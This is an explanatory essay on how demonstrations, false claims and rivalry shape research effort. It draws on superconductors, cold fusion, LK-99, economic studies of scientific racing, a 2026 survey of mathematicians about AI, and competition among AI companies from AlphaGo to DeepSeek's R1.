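In 1983, as DARPA was starting its billion-dollar computing programme, two researchers at IBM's laboratory near Zurich began a much smaller search for better superconductors. The idea seemed far-fetched, and they ran the search as a confidential "submarine project", according to the University of Zurich, where one of them taught.

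A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a critical temperature. The highest known critical temperature had been 23.3 kelvin (K), or about −250 °C, since 1973. Reaching such temperatures usually took liquid helium, which is expensive.

### Why 30 kelvin looked like a limit

According to the theory physicists had used since 1957, vibrations of the atoms in a material pull its electrons into pairs, and the pairs move without resistance. The critical temperature is roughly

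*T* = 1.13 × Θ × *e*<sup>−1/λ</sup>,

where Θ is a temperature that is higher the faster the atoms vibrate, and λ measures how strongly the vibrations act on the electrons. If Θ is 300 K and λ is 0.3, the critical temperature is 12 K. If λ is 0.4, it is 28 K.

The formula allows superconductivity above 30 K, since a λ of 0.5 would give 46 K, but it was difficult to find a material with a high enough λ. If the vibrations act too strongly, the electrons get stuck and the material becomes an insulator. This happened when researchers changed the composition of an oxide of barium, lead and bismuth to try to improve on its 13 K transition temperature. Most physicists put the limit at about 30–40 K, according to innovation.world, and the record had not moved for more than a decade.

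This limit was an unproven judgement, like Minsky and Papert's opinion of multilayer networks. Alex Müller, the senior of the two IBM researchers, knew of calculations suggesting that hydrogen under two or three million atmospheres of pressure might superconduct at about 100 K.

### From 35 K to 92 K

Müller and his former student Georg Bednorz searched among oxides, most of which conduct electricity poorly. They looked for metal ions that distort the arrangement of atoms around them, because they expected such distortions to make λ large. They tried nickel compounds for two years without success. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), Bednorz and Müller recalled that they began to wonder whether their target existed. They thought the project probably survived only because they got better access to equipment. Until then, Bednorz had borrowed another group's instruments late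 in the evening.

In late 1985 Bednorz read an article by French chemists about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper, which interested them as a catalyst. He made samples within a day, but put off measuring them because of a visit from IBM's research director and a long holiday. In mid-January 1986 he saw the resistance of one sample fall by half at 11 K. Within two weeks he and Müller had made samples whose resistance began to fall at 35 K.

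Many earlier reports of high critical temperatures could not be reproduced, so Bednorz and Müller cautiously titled their September 1986 paper "Possible High Tc Superconductivity". That autumn they showed that the material expels magnetic fields, the other defining property of a superconductor besides zero resistance, but their first audiences were still sceptical.

Other physicists took notice once a second laboratory, at the University of Tokyo, confirmed the result in November. The Tokyo group announced this at a meeting in Boston in early December, which Rowell (1991), in *High‐Temperature Superconductivity*, thought was the moment many in the field remembered best. Paul Chu's group at the University of Houston found that the material superconducted at almost 50 K under pressure. The group then replaced the lanthanum with yttrium, which has smaller ions, and reached 92 K. Nitrogen boils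 at 77 K, so liquid nitrogen could cool the new material, and it is far cheaper than liquid helium. Dozens of groups repeated the experiment and identified the exact compound within days.

On 18 March 1987 the American Physical Society held a special session on the new materials at the New York Hilton. Physicists began queuing at 5:30 p.m., and the crowd surged forward when the doors opened at 6:45. One physicist recalled in Time's *Superconductors!* that he had walked in, "but it wasn't under my own power". *Experience the 1987 "Woodstock of Physics" Online* (Conover, 2016) reports that thousands crammed into the session. The 51 talks went on late into the night.

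*On The Crest Of A Superconductivity Tsunami* (Pendlebury, 1988) reports that researchers published several hundred papers on superconductivity in the early months of 1987. *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors* (Barth and Marx) counts about 65,000 articles and patents on copper-oxide superconductors by March 2006, only 25 of them from before 1985. Annual output peaked around 1989 and then fell by 70–80%, while scientific publishing as a whole roughly doubled.

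Governments treated superconductivity research as a race with Japan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Superconductivity Research Faulted* reported that the US government planned to spend $95 million on it, almost half for defence. By mid-1988, interest had died down in the US but not in Japan.

The fastest progress came before most of the effort. The record critical temperature rose from 23 K to 92 K in little more than a year, largely because chemists could swap one element for another and quickly measure the result. Over the next two decades, researchers published tens of thousands of papers but raised the record only to about 133 K at ordinary pressure, and they found no generally accepted explanation of why the materials superconduct.

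### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases millions of times more energy per reaction than burning fuel. Nuclei repel one another, so fusion reactors heat them to millions of degrees to make them collide hard enough to fuse. Pons and Fleischmann passed an electric current through a jar of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. Their palladium electrode absorbed deuterium, and they claimed to have measured more heat than any chemical process could explain.

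Scientists around the world began trying to repeat the cold fusion experiment within hours of its announcement, according to *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the report of an Energy Research Advisory Board panel that the US energy secretary had requested in April. The panel estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on such experiments. Utah's legislature voted $5 million for research in the state.

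| Source of the results | Groups reporting extra heat | Groups reporting none |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published, submitted or in press | 5 | 13 |
| Unpublished reports and private communications | 11 | 13 |

The panel doubted the positive results for two main reasons. First, the heat came without the other products of fusion. To produce one watt, about 10<sup>12</sup> pairs of deuterium nuclei must fuse every second, and about half of those reactions should release a neutron. Pons and Fleischmann's own neutron count was a billion times too low. Second, deuterium nuclei are farther apart in palladium than in ordinary deuterium gas, where theory predicts only one fusion reaction a year in a mass equal to the Sun's.

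The second was that the heat was hard to measure. A cell running at 4 volts and 1 ampere receives 4 watts. About 1.5 watts goes into splitting heavy water into gases, which carry that energy away, and the other 2.5 watts should appear as heat. If a fifth of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases 0.3 watts, which looks like extra heat equal to 8% of the power supplied. Most experimenters who avoided this uncertainty by deliberately recombining all the gas found no extra heat.

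Recombination cannot explain every result. Some groups reported far more than 8%, and the panel could not account for occasional bursts of heat. But when a group that reported the effect gave its cells or materials to another laboratory, the second laboratory usually did not confirm it. On their visits, the panel's members never saw a cell that was said to be producing extra heat at the time.

Supporters admitted that the experiment worked only sometimes, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failure as one of the times it didn't work. The panel therefore declined to say that every claim had been disproved. In November 1989 it recommended against any special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. The Department of Energy (1990) agreed, and most of the work ended. A later review of the Utah experiments, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Review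 Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*, found evidence of extra heat but no proof that fusion had caused it.

### Google's second look

In 2015 Matthew Trevithick of Google decided that the earlier cold fusion failures might have been technical and recruited about 30 researchers for a new attempt. They worked in secret with $10 million from Google, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). They tested 420 samples of nickel powder for extra heat and found none. They also repeated a 1990s experiment that had reportedly produced tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and saw no increase in it.

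A third test was less conclusive. Supporters had long said that fusion starts only when palladium holds at least 0.875 hydrogen atoms per metal atom, compared with about 0.7 normally. The team exceeded 0.875 only twice in several dozen attempts, so it barely tested the claim.

Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, reported no evidence of the effect. They argued that the failures after 1989 had effectively disqualified the whole subject from further study, including conventional research on metals that hold a lot of hydrogen. Curtis Berlinguette's laboratory in Vancouver later applied what it had learned to a different experiment, firing deuterium ions into palladium to cause conventional fusion. According to Berlinguette's *The Thunderbird Reactor*, using electricity to load more deuterium into the metal raised the fusion rate by 15%. The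 device uses far more energy than it produces.

### LK-99, 2023

On 22 July 2023 a team led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim at a small company in Seoul posted papers online about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They said it superconducted at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K, hotter than boiling water. Their evidence included a sharp fall in resistance and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

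The claim spread quickly on social media and moved share prices. Some early theoretical calculations encouraged it, but they relied on untested assumptions about the material's structure. Experimenters around the world tried to make LK-99, and Garisto, a journalist writing in Nature, described how they settled the question in about three weeks:

1. On 7 August a team at Peking University reported that its samples also half-floated, but because they were weakly magnetic, like iron filings.
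2. On 8 August a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences traced the fall in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity that the recipe produces. A sample with 70% copper sulphide showed the sharp fall, and one with 5% did not.
3. On 14 August a team at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart reported pure crystals of LK-99. They were purple, transparent and insulating.

Prashant Jain, a chemist in Illinois, had recognised 104.8 °C, the temperature of the fall, because copper sulphide changes structure at about that temperature. "I was almost in disbelief that they missed it," he said.

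Chu, whose group had helped reach 92 K in 1987, thought most of these tests had been hasty, so his laboratory checked again. In *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) reproduced the electrical and magnetic effects in samples containing copper sulphide and in pure copper sulphide, but not in LK-99 made without it. In December a Korean committee reported that eight institutes in the country had found no superconductivity. The original team had not supplied samples for cross-checking, according to KED Global's *Academics say no scientific proof for LK-99 as superconductor* (2023).

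### What checking cost

| | Copper oxides | Cold fusion | LK-99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a laboratory needed | Furnace and low-temperature instruments | Palladium, heavy water and very accurate heat measurements | Furnace, magnet and resistance meter |
| Time from publication or announcement to a widely accepted answer | About three months | About eight months, with some dissent since | About three weeks |
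| What remained | A new class of materials | A few persistent groups and some knowledge of hydrogen in metals | Pure crystals and a warning about copper sulphide |

Cheap experiments attracted many people to all three claims and also made errors easier to find. A 2020 paper, however, reported superconductivity at 288 K under a pressure of more than two million atmospheres, which few laboratories can produce, and the journal did not retract it until 2022. Cold fusion experiments were cheap, but the dispute was slow to settle because the measurements were difficult and nobody could explain all the positive results. Researchers who tested LK-99 found no superconductivity and showed what had caused the misleading signals.

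The false claims about cold fusion and LK-99 show the effect of perceived feasibility more clearly than flight or ImageNet does. European aircraft builders could learn from Wilbur Wright's working machine, and ImageNet entrants could copy the winner's code. The people who rushed to follow up the two false claims had only recipes that did not work, so the belief that they might work was enough to increase research effort.

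Whether those rushes were wasteful depends on how likely the claims seemed beforehand. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, a good laboratory would reproduce a real effect half the time, each test costs $1 million, and confirming a real effect early would be worth $100 billion. The first test has an expected value of $500 million. Each failure roughly halves the chance that the claim is true, so the ninth test is worth about $2 million and the tenth slightly less than it costs. If the initial chance is one in a million, the first test is worth only $50,000 and should not be run.

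Nuclear physicists could reasonably have put cold fusion near the lower figure, because it contradicted half a century of measurements. A chemist who knew less about them could reasonably have been more hopeful. Even at 1%, the 42 groups on the panel's lists look like too many, but most started before anyone else had results to learn from, and the early results conflicted, which was a good reason for more tests.

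A few tens of millions of dollars seems a tolerable price for checking cold fusion, though better coordination could have reduced it. The checks on LK-99 took most researchers only a few weeks. Ignoring claims that most experts doubt would have saved this effort, but it would also have delayed research on the copper-oxide superconductors, which few physicists took seriously until the Tokyo group repeated the experiment.

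## Measured effects of competition and expectations on researchers, 1994–2026

The rushes after the cold fusion and LK-99 announcements show that believing a goal is feasible can lead laboratories to pursue it. They do not show how much a rival changes how quickly or carefully researchers work, because every laboratory heard the news at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Economists have found cases in which some researchers faced a rival, or heard news of one, while similar researchers did not.

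### Do drug companies race?

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, found that a drug company's research spending on a disease was only weakly related to its rivals' spending, after allowing for companies reacting to the same scientific advances. Those reactions explained much of what had looked like companies responding to each other. The study used internal records of individual research programmes at ten large companies to test whether they were racing, in which case each should have changed its spending in response to its competitors'. Racing seemed likely because a patent on a new medicine keeps everyone else from selling it.

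A company's research was also more productive when its rivals were getting results in the same area, which suggests that companies learned from one another. The study's two main weaknesses are that scientific opportunity is hard to measure and that these companies may have had less reason to race than a lab in a winner-takes-all model, because a second drug of the same type can still earn a lot of money.

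News of a rival's failure could lead a company to keep developing its own drug, because it would face less competition, or to drop it, because the failure suggests that the drug won't work. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) compared companies' decisions to drop drugs after such news with their decisions about drugs that the news did not concern. Companies became more than twice as likely to drop a drug after a competitor abandoned one for the same disease that used the same technology.

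Doubt about feasibility therefore outweighed the appeal of having fewer competitors, as it can in economic models where labs learn from each other's failures. Krieger's comparison is weaker if some other event, such as a new safety finding, led both companies to quit. It also cannot show how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked.

### Rushed protein structures

Structural biology is one of the few fields that keep an objective record of how well each piece of research was done. To find the shape of a protein, researchers usually grow a crystal of it, fire X-rays at the crystal and fit a three-dimensional model to the resulting pattern. They deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records how sharp the data are and how well the model fits them.

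In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 proteins whose structures had been solved for the first time. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only what was known beforehand, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared a promising protein, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with an unpromising one at the 10th.

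Teams raced to determine the structures of about 10% of promising proteins, compared with 6% of unpromising ones. Researchers finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The same lead scientist did worse work on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, so careless researchers choosing fashionable topics doesn't fully explain the gap.

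Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule made little difference, but size is only one source of difficulty, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less to lose by coming second. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their work on promising proteins should have suffered as much as other laboratories' work did.

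The table gives the change from an unpromising protein to a promising one, worked out from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| | Structural-genomics groups | Other laboratories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 |

Hill and Stein attribute the differences in the last column to competition. The comparison is imperfect because the structural-genomics groups chose smaller and simpler proteins and had different aims. But if those groups also cared somewhat about being first, the comparison understates the effect of competition.

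Poor quality matters most to people designing drugs, who need a detailed structure of the protein. About 35% of the other laboratories' structures were not detailed enough by one proposed standard. Later teams usually produced better versions, so most of the loss was temporary, but improving a structure nearly always takes a new experiment. Assuming about $120,000 per repeat, Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Allowing for uncertainty in the cost of each repeat widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. In return, other scientists got a rough structure some months earlier.

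Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied only how likely a rival seemed. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. They told a random half that there was less than a 10% chance of another team doing something very similar, and the rest that the chance was above 90%. The first group expected to finish in 17 months, and the second in 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks. The largest cuts, of 5–10%, were in repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

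Only 309 of just over 3,000 biologists answered, and they described what they would do, which may differ from what they do. But when Hill and Stein sent the same questions to nearly 100,000 scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, the 8,237 who replied also said they would hurry if they had a rival. The effect on time appeared in every field.

### What losing costs, and what scientists fear

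A scientist is "scooped" when another team publishes the same discovery first. How hard it is worth racing depends on how much the scooped team loses, and most economic models assume it loses everything. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the loss using a delay in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps a new structure hidden for two to six months after it is deposited. If two teams deposit the same protein within that time, neither can have copied the other, and both have finished the work. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

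The losing team was only 2.6% less likely to publish its paper, but the paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It also received 21% fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and scooped newcomers received 34% fewer.

Chance does not entirely decide these races, and better teams may win more often, which would make losing look more harmful than it is. But Hill and Stein found the results hard to predict, with little-known laboratories often beating famous ones. A larger gap in the evidence is that teams may give up and leave no record if they hear of a rival's success early on. Some teams lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that had already finished when they lost, and they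 changed the direction of their research, using the time to add structures and study what the protein does.

Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they thought the risks were.

| | Scientists' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submitting and publishing a paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

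The scientists' estimates in the first and last rows imply that they expect to lose about 16% of a paper's citations to rivals on average (0.27 × 0.59). The same calculation with the measured figures gives 0.6%, about a twenty-fifth as much. The comparison is rough because the survey described one hypothetical project, while the measured figures cover projects of all kinds. But when Hill and Stein compared the scientists' answers with the most similar real projects, the answers were still too pessimistic.

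Much of the competitive pressure in this field is therefore exaggerated. Better information might persuade some scientists to slow down, but it would not remove all the risk of being scooped, since the measured risk may be low partly because everyone hurries.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

Competition from a rival company changed the public timetable of the Human Genome Project. This international programme, funded mainly by the American government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, began in 1990 and planned to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998, when the project had finished less than a tenth of the work, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would do it in three years for a fraction of the cost.

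The Wellcome Trust responded within days by raising its contribution so that its laboratory near Cambridge could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. That autumn the public project moved its target for the finished sequence from 2005 to the end of 2003 and added an intermediate goal of a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the target for the draft up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003.

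The project therefore finished about two years ahead of the old schedule, but competition from Celera doesn't explain all of that gain. Faster sequencing machines came on the market in 1998–99, and the public laboratories bought large numbers of them. Celera's parent company made the most popular model, so it helped the public project while competing with it. Two leaders of the public project, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had also proposed in 1994 to finish by 2001 by accepting slightly lower accuracy. If its funders had agreed earlier, the project could probably have gone faster without a competitor. The evidence that competition led to the draft is stronger, because the official plan had not included one before Venter's announcement.

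To produce the draft, the public laboratories put off the slow work of closing gaps and correcting errors. The draft they published in 2001 lacked about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most genes, and had around 150,000 gaps. As with the protein structures, they later fixed most of these defects, and by 2004 only 341 gaps remained. Funding also became concentrated in a few large centres, at the expense of smaller laboratories that had expected to take part.

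The race with Celera brought the sequence forward, but Celera's restrictions discouraged people from using part of it for a time. Celera sold access to its data and limited what customers could do with it. For genes that Celera sequenced first, these limits lasted until the public project sequenced the same gene, which took up to two years. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared these genes with others and found 20–30% less later research and product development on them. She found similar effects when she followed the same genes before and after they became public, which suggests that the gap did not arise only because Celera sequenced less interesting genes first.

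### Contests with known rivals

In prize contests, unlike most research, outsiders can see who the competitors are and what they know about each other. In *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), Daniel Gross studied online contests in which companies pay for the best new logo. The company rates designs from one to five stars during the contest, so designers can tell how they are doing. Gross used image-comparison software to determine whether each new entry was original or a small variation on the designer's previous one.

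In the logo competitions Gross studied, designers with a top rating and no strong rival mostly made small changes to what had already worked. They were more likely to try something new when a rival had an equally good rating, and most likely when they faced only one strong competitor. When they faced several, they tended to stop submitting. Designers could not predict when ratings would arrive, which helped Gross separate the effect of competition from the effect of talent. Unlike a hard technical goal, however, a logo takes hours to produce and is known to be achievable.

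Adding competitors may help more on harder problems. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 software contests run by TopCoder. Adding competitors reduced each one's effort but raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. For problems that drew on several areas of knowledge, where it was unclear which approach would work, the second effect was larger and the best solution improved. For more routine problems, the loss of effort had the larger effect.

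Adding competitors can raise the chance that someone solves a hard problem, even if it discourages everyone. If ten competitors each have an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If ten more join and discouragement lowers everyone's chance to 4.5%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 60%. But if each of the original ten had a 60% chance, someone would almost certainly solve the problem without the newcomers, who would mainly reduce the quality of everybody's work.

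Discouragement also depends on ability. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) later studied 755 TopCoder contests in which the company assigned contestants to groups at random. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. This is some of the best evidence that competition itself changes performance, although the contests lasted little more than an hour.

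Public leaderboards could discourage people who are far behind while spurring on those near the top. Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall studied this in *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021), using contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. They fitted a model of when contestants submit entries and when they quit, then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. On average, showing the rankings led to more entries and better winning scores, despite discouraging some contestants. The result depends on how well the model describes people's decisions. Kaggle's contestants can also keep submitting at little cost, while a laboratory that has fallen behind may have to spend millions to find out whether it can catch up.

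### Deceived cyclists and the four-minute mile

Sports scientists can deceive people about what is possible and measure the effect within minutes. In *Effects of Deception on Exercise Performance*, Stone and colleagues (2012) had nine trained cyclists ride four kilometres on stationary bicycles against a figure on a screen. The cyclists believed that the figure was repeating their own earlier ride. This was true in one trial, but in another the researchers secretly set the figure to produce 2% more power. The cyclists went faster against the enhanced figure than against the accurate one, so the presence of a competitor was not the only thing that helped.

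The gain was small. Air resistance rises steeply with speed, so 2% more power saves only two or three seconds in a six-minute ride. In a second experiment, published in 2017, the same research group tested 2% and 5% deceptions on ten cyclists. As in the first experiment, the cyclists beat their earlier times when the deception was 2%, but they did not when it was 5%. The false belief helped only by letting them use a little energy they had been holding back.

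Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes on 6 May 1954, and only one other man, the Australian John Landy, did so in the following twelve months. Three more did so in a single race in London on 28 May 1955. Motivational speakers tell a much larger version of this story, in which everyone thought a four-minute mile was physically impossible until Bannister ran one, and dozens of runners then did the same within a year.

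The record times do not show much of a barrier either. Between 1923 and 1945 the world record for the mile fell from 4:10.4 to 4:01.4, or about 0.41 seconds a year. The last column below projects the record forward at that rate.

| Date | Runner | Record | Continuing the 1923–45 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | Gunder Hägg | 4:01.4 | 4:01.4 |
| May 1954 | Roger Bannister | 3:59.4 | 3:57.8 |
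| June 1954 | John Landy | 3:58.0 | 3:57.7 |
| July 1957 | Derek Ibbotson | 3:57.2 | 3:56.5 |
| August 1958 | Herb Elliott | 3:54.5 | 3:56.0 |
| June 1967 | Jim Ryun | 3:51.1 | 3:52.4 |

The record did stand for nearly nine years and then fall quickly, which fits the story. But by 1967 it was only 1.3 seconds ahead of the old trend, and the pause has another explanation. Hägg and his fellow Swede Arne Andersson had cut five seconds from the record in three years by racing each other while most of Europe was at war. Swedish officials then banned both for taking payments, and runners elsewhere had lost years of training. The record began to look vulnerable again when Bannister, Landy and the American Wes Santee were all trying to break it.

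Landy is the best evidence for the popular account. He had run just over 4:02 several times before Bannister's race, and 46 days after it he ran 3:58.0 in Finland. The track was faster than he was used to, and Chris Chataway, one of Bannister's pacemakers, was chasing him. Belief may also have helped, but one race isn't enough to distinguish its effect from those of the track and the opponent.

Even a clear effect in sport would be weak evidence about research. A runner with a 4:02 mile knows the method, needs to do the same thing about 1% faster, and can see at once from the clock whether it worked. Widrow's group at Stanford could not have trained a neural network with several layers by trying 1% harder, because nobody there knew how. Confidence might have kept them working on the problem for longer, but that is a different effect, which no six-minute experiment can measure. Researchers,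 unlike runners, also need someone to fund a laboratory before they can try.

### Mathematicians and a much stronger rival

In 2026 young mathematicians faced competition from AI, which was improving much faster than they could. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about AI and published the results in October. The main question, as quoted in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), was whether respondents' chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months".

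| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

These answers look like the discouragement effect, but the respondents were worried about funding as well as about being beaten to a proof. Nearly 70% feared that money for pure mathematics would move to private AI laboratories, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an account of the survey for Chinese readers. One respondent asked why a university would pay a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year if it could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use instead. A mathematician could leave because of worries about funding while still being confident of solving good problems.

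Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could concentrate on explaining proofs that machines find, but more than half of the respondents said they would rather leave the profession than do only that. When asked why they had chosen mathematics, respondents ranked understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty above solving problems.

Competitive pressure had also changed how some respondents worked. About 17% were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, which DeepTech attributes mostly to fear of falling behind. Several had stopped discussing unfinished work or listing ideas for future research in their papers. One described a visitor who had agreed to work on a group's problem without AI, then emailed the group an AI-generated proof a few days later. If such cases make mathematicians secretive, that secrecy could slow research even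 among those who stay.

The survey's sample is a serious weakness. It began as a questionnaire for one department and spread to nearly 60 institutions, so its response rate is unknown, and the most upset people may have been the most likely to reply. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic. That sample is even smaller and no more random, but it suggests that the mood varied.

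The main question also covered only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% gave the same answer as someone who had decided to quit. The survey measured expectations, not effort, and did not track how many hours anyone worked or who left. The structural biologists greatly overestimated the danger from their rivals. The mathematicians may have done the same, or they may have underestimated the danger, because they answered before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

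## Demonstrations, doubts and rivalry in large AI models, 2016–2026

The young mathematicians of 2026 had little hope of matching their rival, but the companies that build AI have usually been more evenly matched. In the past decade, when one company demonstrated something new, another often caught up within about a year because it already had most of the staff and computers it needed. Rivals learned different things from each demonstration. DeepMind published AlphaGo's method and OpenAI withheld o1's, while ChatGPT mainly showed that the public wanted such a product.

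### AlphaGo and two government plans

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. A programme of that size takes more than two days to design, so the match probably brought forward or enlarged a plan that officials were already preparing.

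In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen that May, too late to have shaped the plan much. Its win over Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016 is a likelier influence. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that Lee's defeat had deeply impressed politicians there, much as Sputnik had impressed Americans. But the Chinese Academy of Engineering had already begun a study of national AI strategy in 2015, and the White House had published its own AI strategy in October 2016.

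DeepMind described AlphaGo's method in a journal two months before the match, so engineers elsewhere soon had both proof that it worked and an account of how to build it. A year later Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, won a computer Go championship in Tokyo. The government's plan is harder to connect with later Chinese progress. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that most alarmed American investors, began in 2023 with money from a private hedge fund.

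### Who copied GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. It used much the same method as before, and the main lesson was that a bigger model trained on more text could do many tasks nobody had specifically trained it for. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities) examines how other organisations followed.

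By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google's own AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computers, but hadn't realized that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size. This is close to, but not quite, a pure effect of perceived feasibility. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, though he thought anything from one to 18 months was plausible.

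Organisations with fewer resources knew what to build, but they lacked computing power and, to a lesser extent, people who had trained large models before. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier's rough cost estimates suggest that it was much cheaper to come second.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) |
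|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the saving probably came from better chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Published methods and free software also helped. EleutherAI, an independent research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 with free computing from CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its equipment. The group got only as far as a model with 20 billion parameters.

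Cottier ranked publicity as the most important factor that made copying easier or more likely. Most of the publicity came after people outside OpenAI began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do, rather than when the paper appeared.

OpenAI had delayed the paper by about four months, according to Cottier, and DeepMind held back Gopher for about nine. Both companies did so partly to slow the spread of a powerful technology. An OpenAI employee recalled that waiting was stressful because it would have hurt OpenAI if someone else had published first. Cottier estimated that another group would have needed about six more months to make the same discovery, so OpenAI may have had more time than it thought. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey similarly overestimated their rivals.

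### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Google learned little from it about how to build a chatbot. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017. The company had also shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because wrong answers could damage the company's reputation.

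Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March and merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

Google's response fits the economists' argument about companies that already profit from an older technology, since a chatbot might replace some of the searches that earned Google advertising income. ChatGPT changed Google's view of the demand for chatbots and of its rival OpenAI, and Google became less cautious. It released Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT came out, because most of the research was already done. Google took until December 2023 to announce Gemini, which it presented as a match for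 GPT-4, released by OpenAI that March.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI published graphs showing that o1's scores rose with more training and with more time to work on each problem. It did not publish the training method and hid most of the written steps from users, so rivals learned that the approach worked but not how to reproduce it.

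DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1 and released the full version, R1, after just over four months, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek published a paper on its method and made R1 open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it. Alibaba had shown a reasoning model in November 2024, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced one on the same day as R1.

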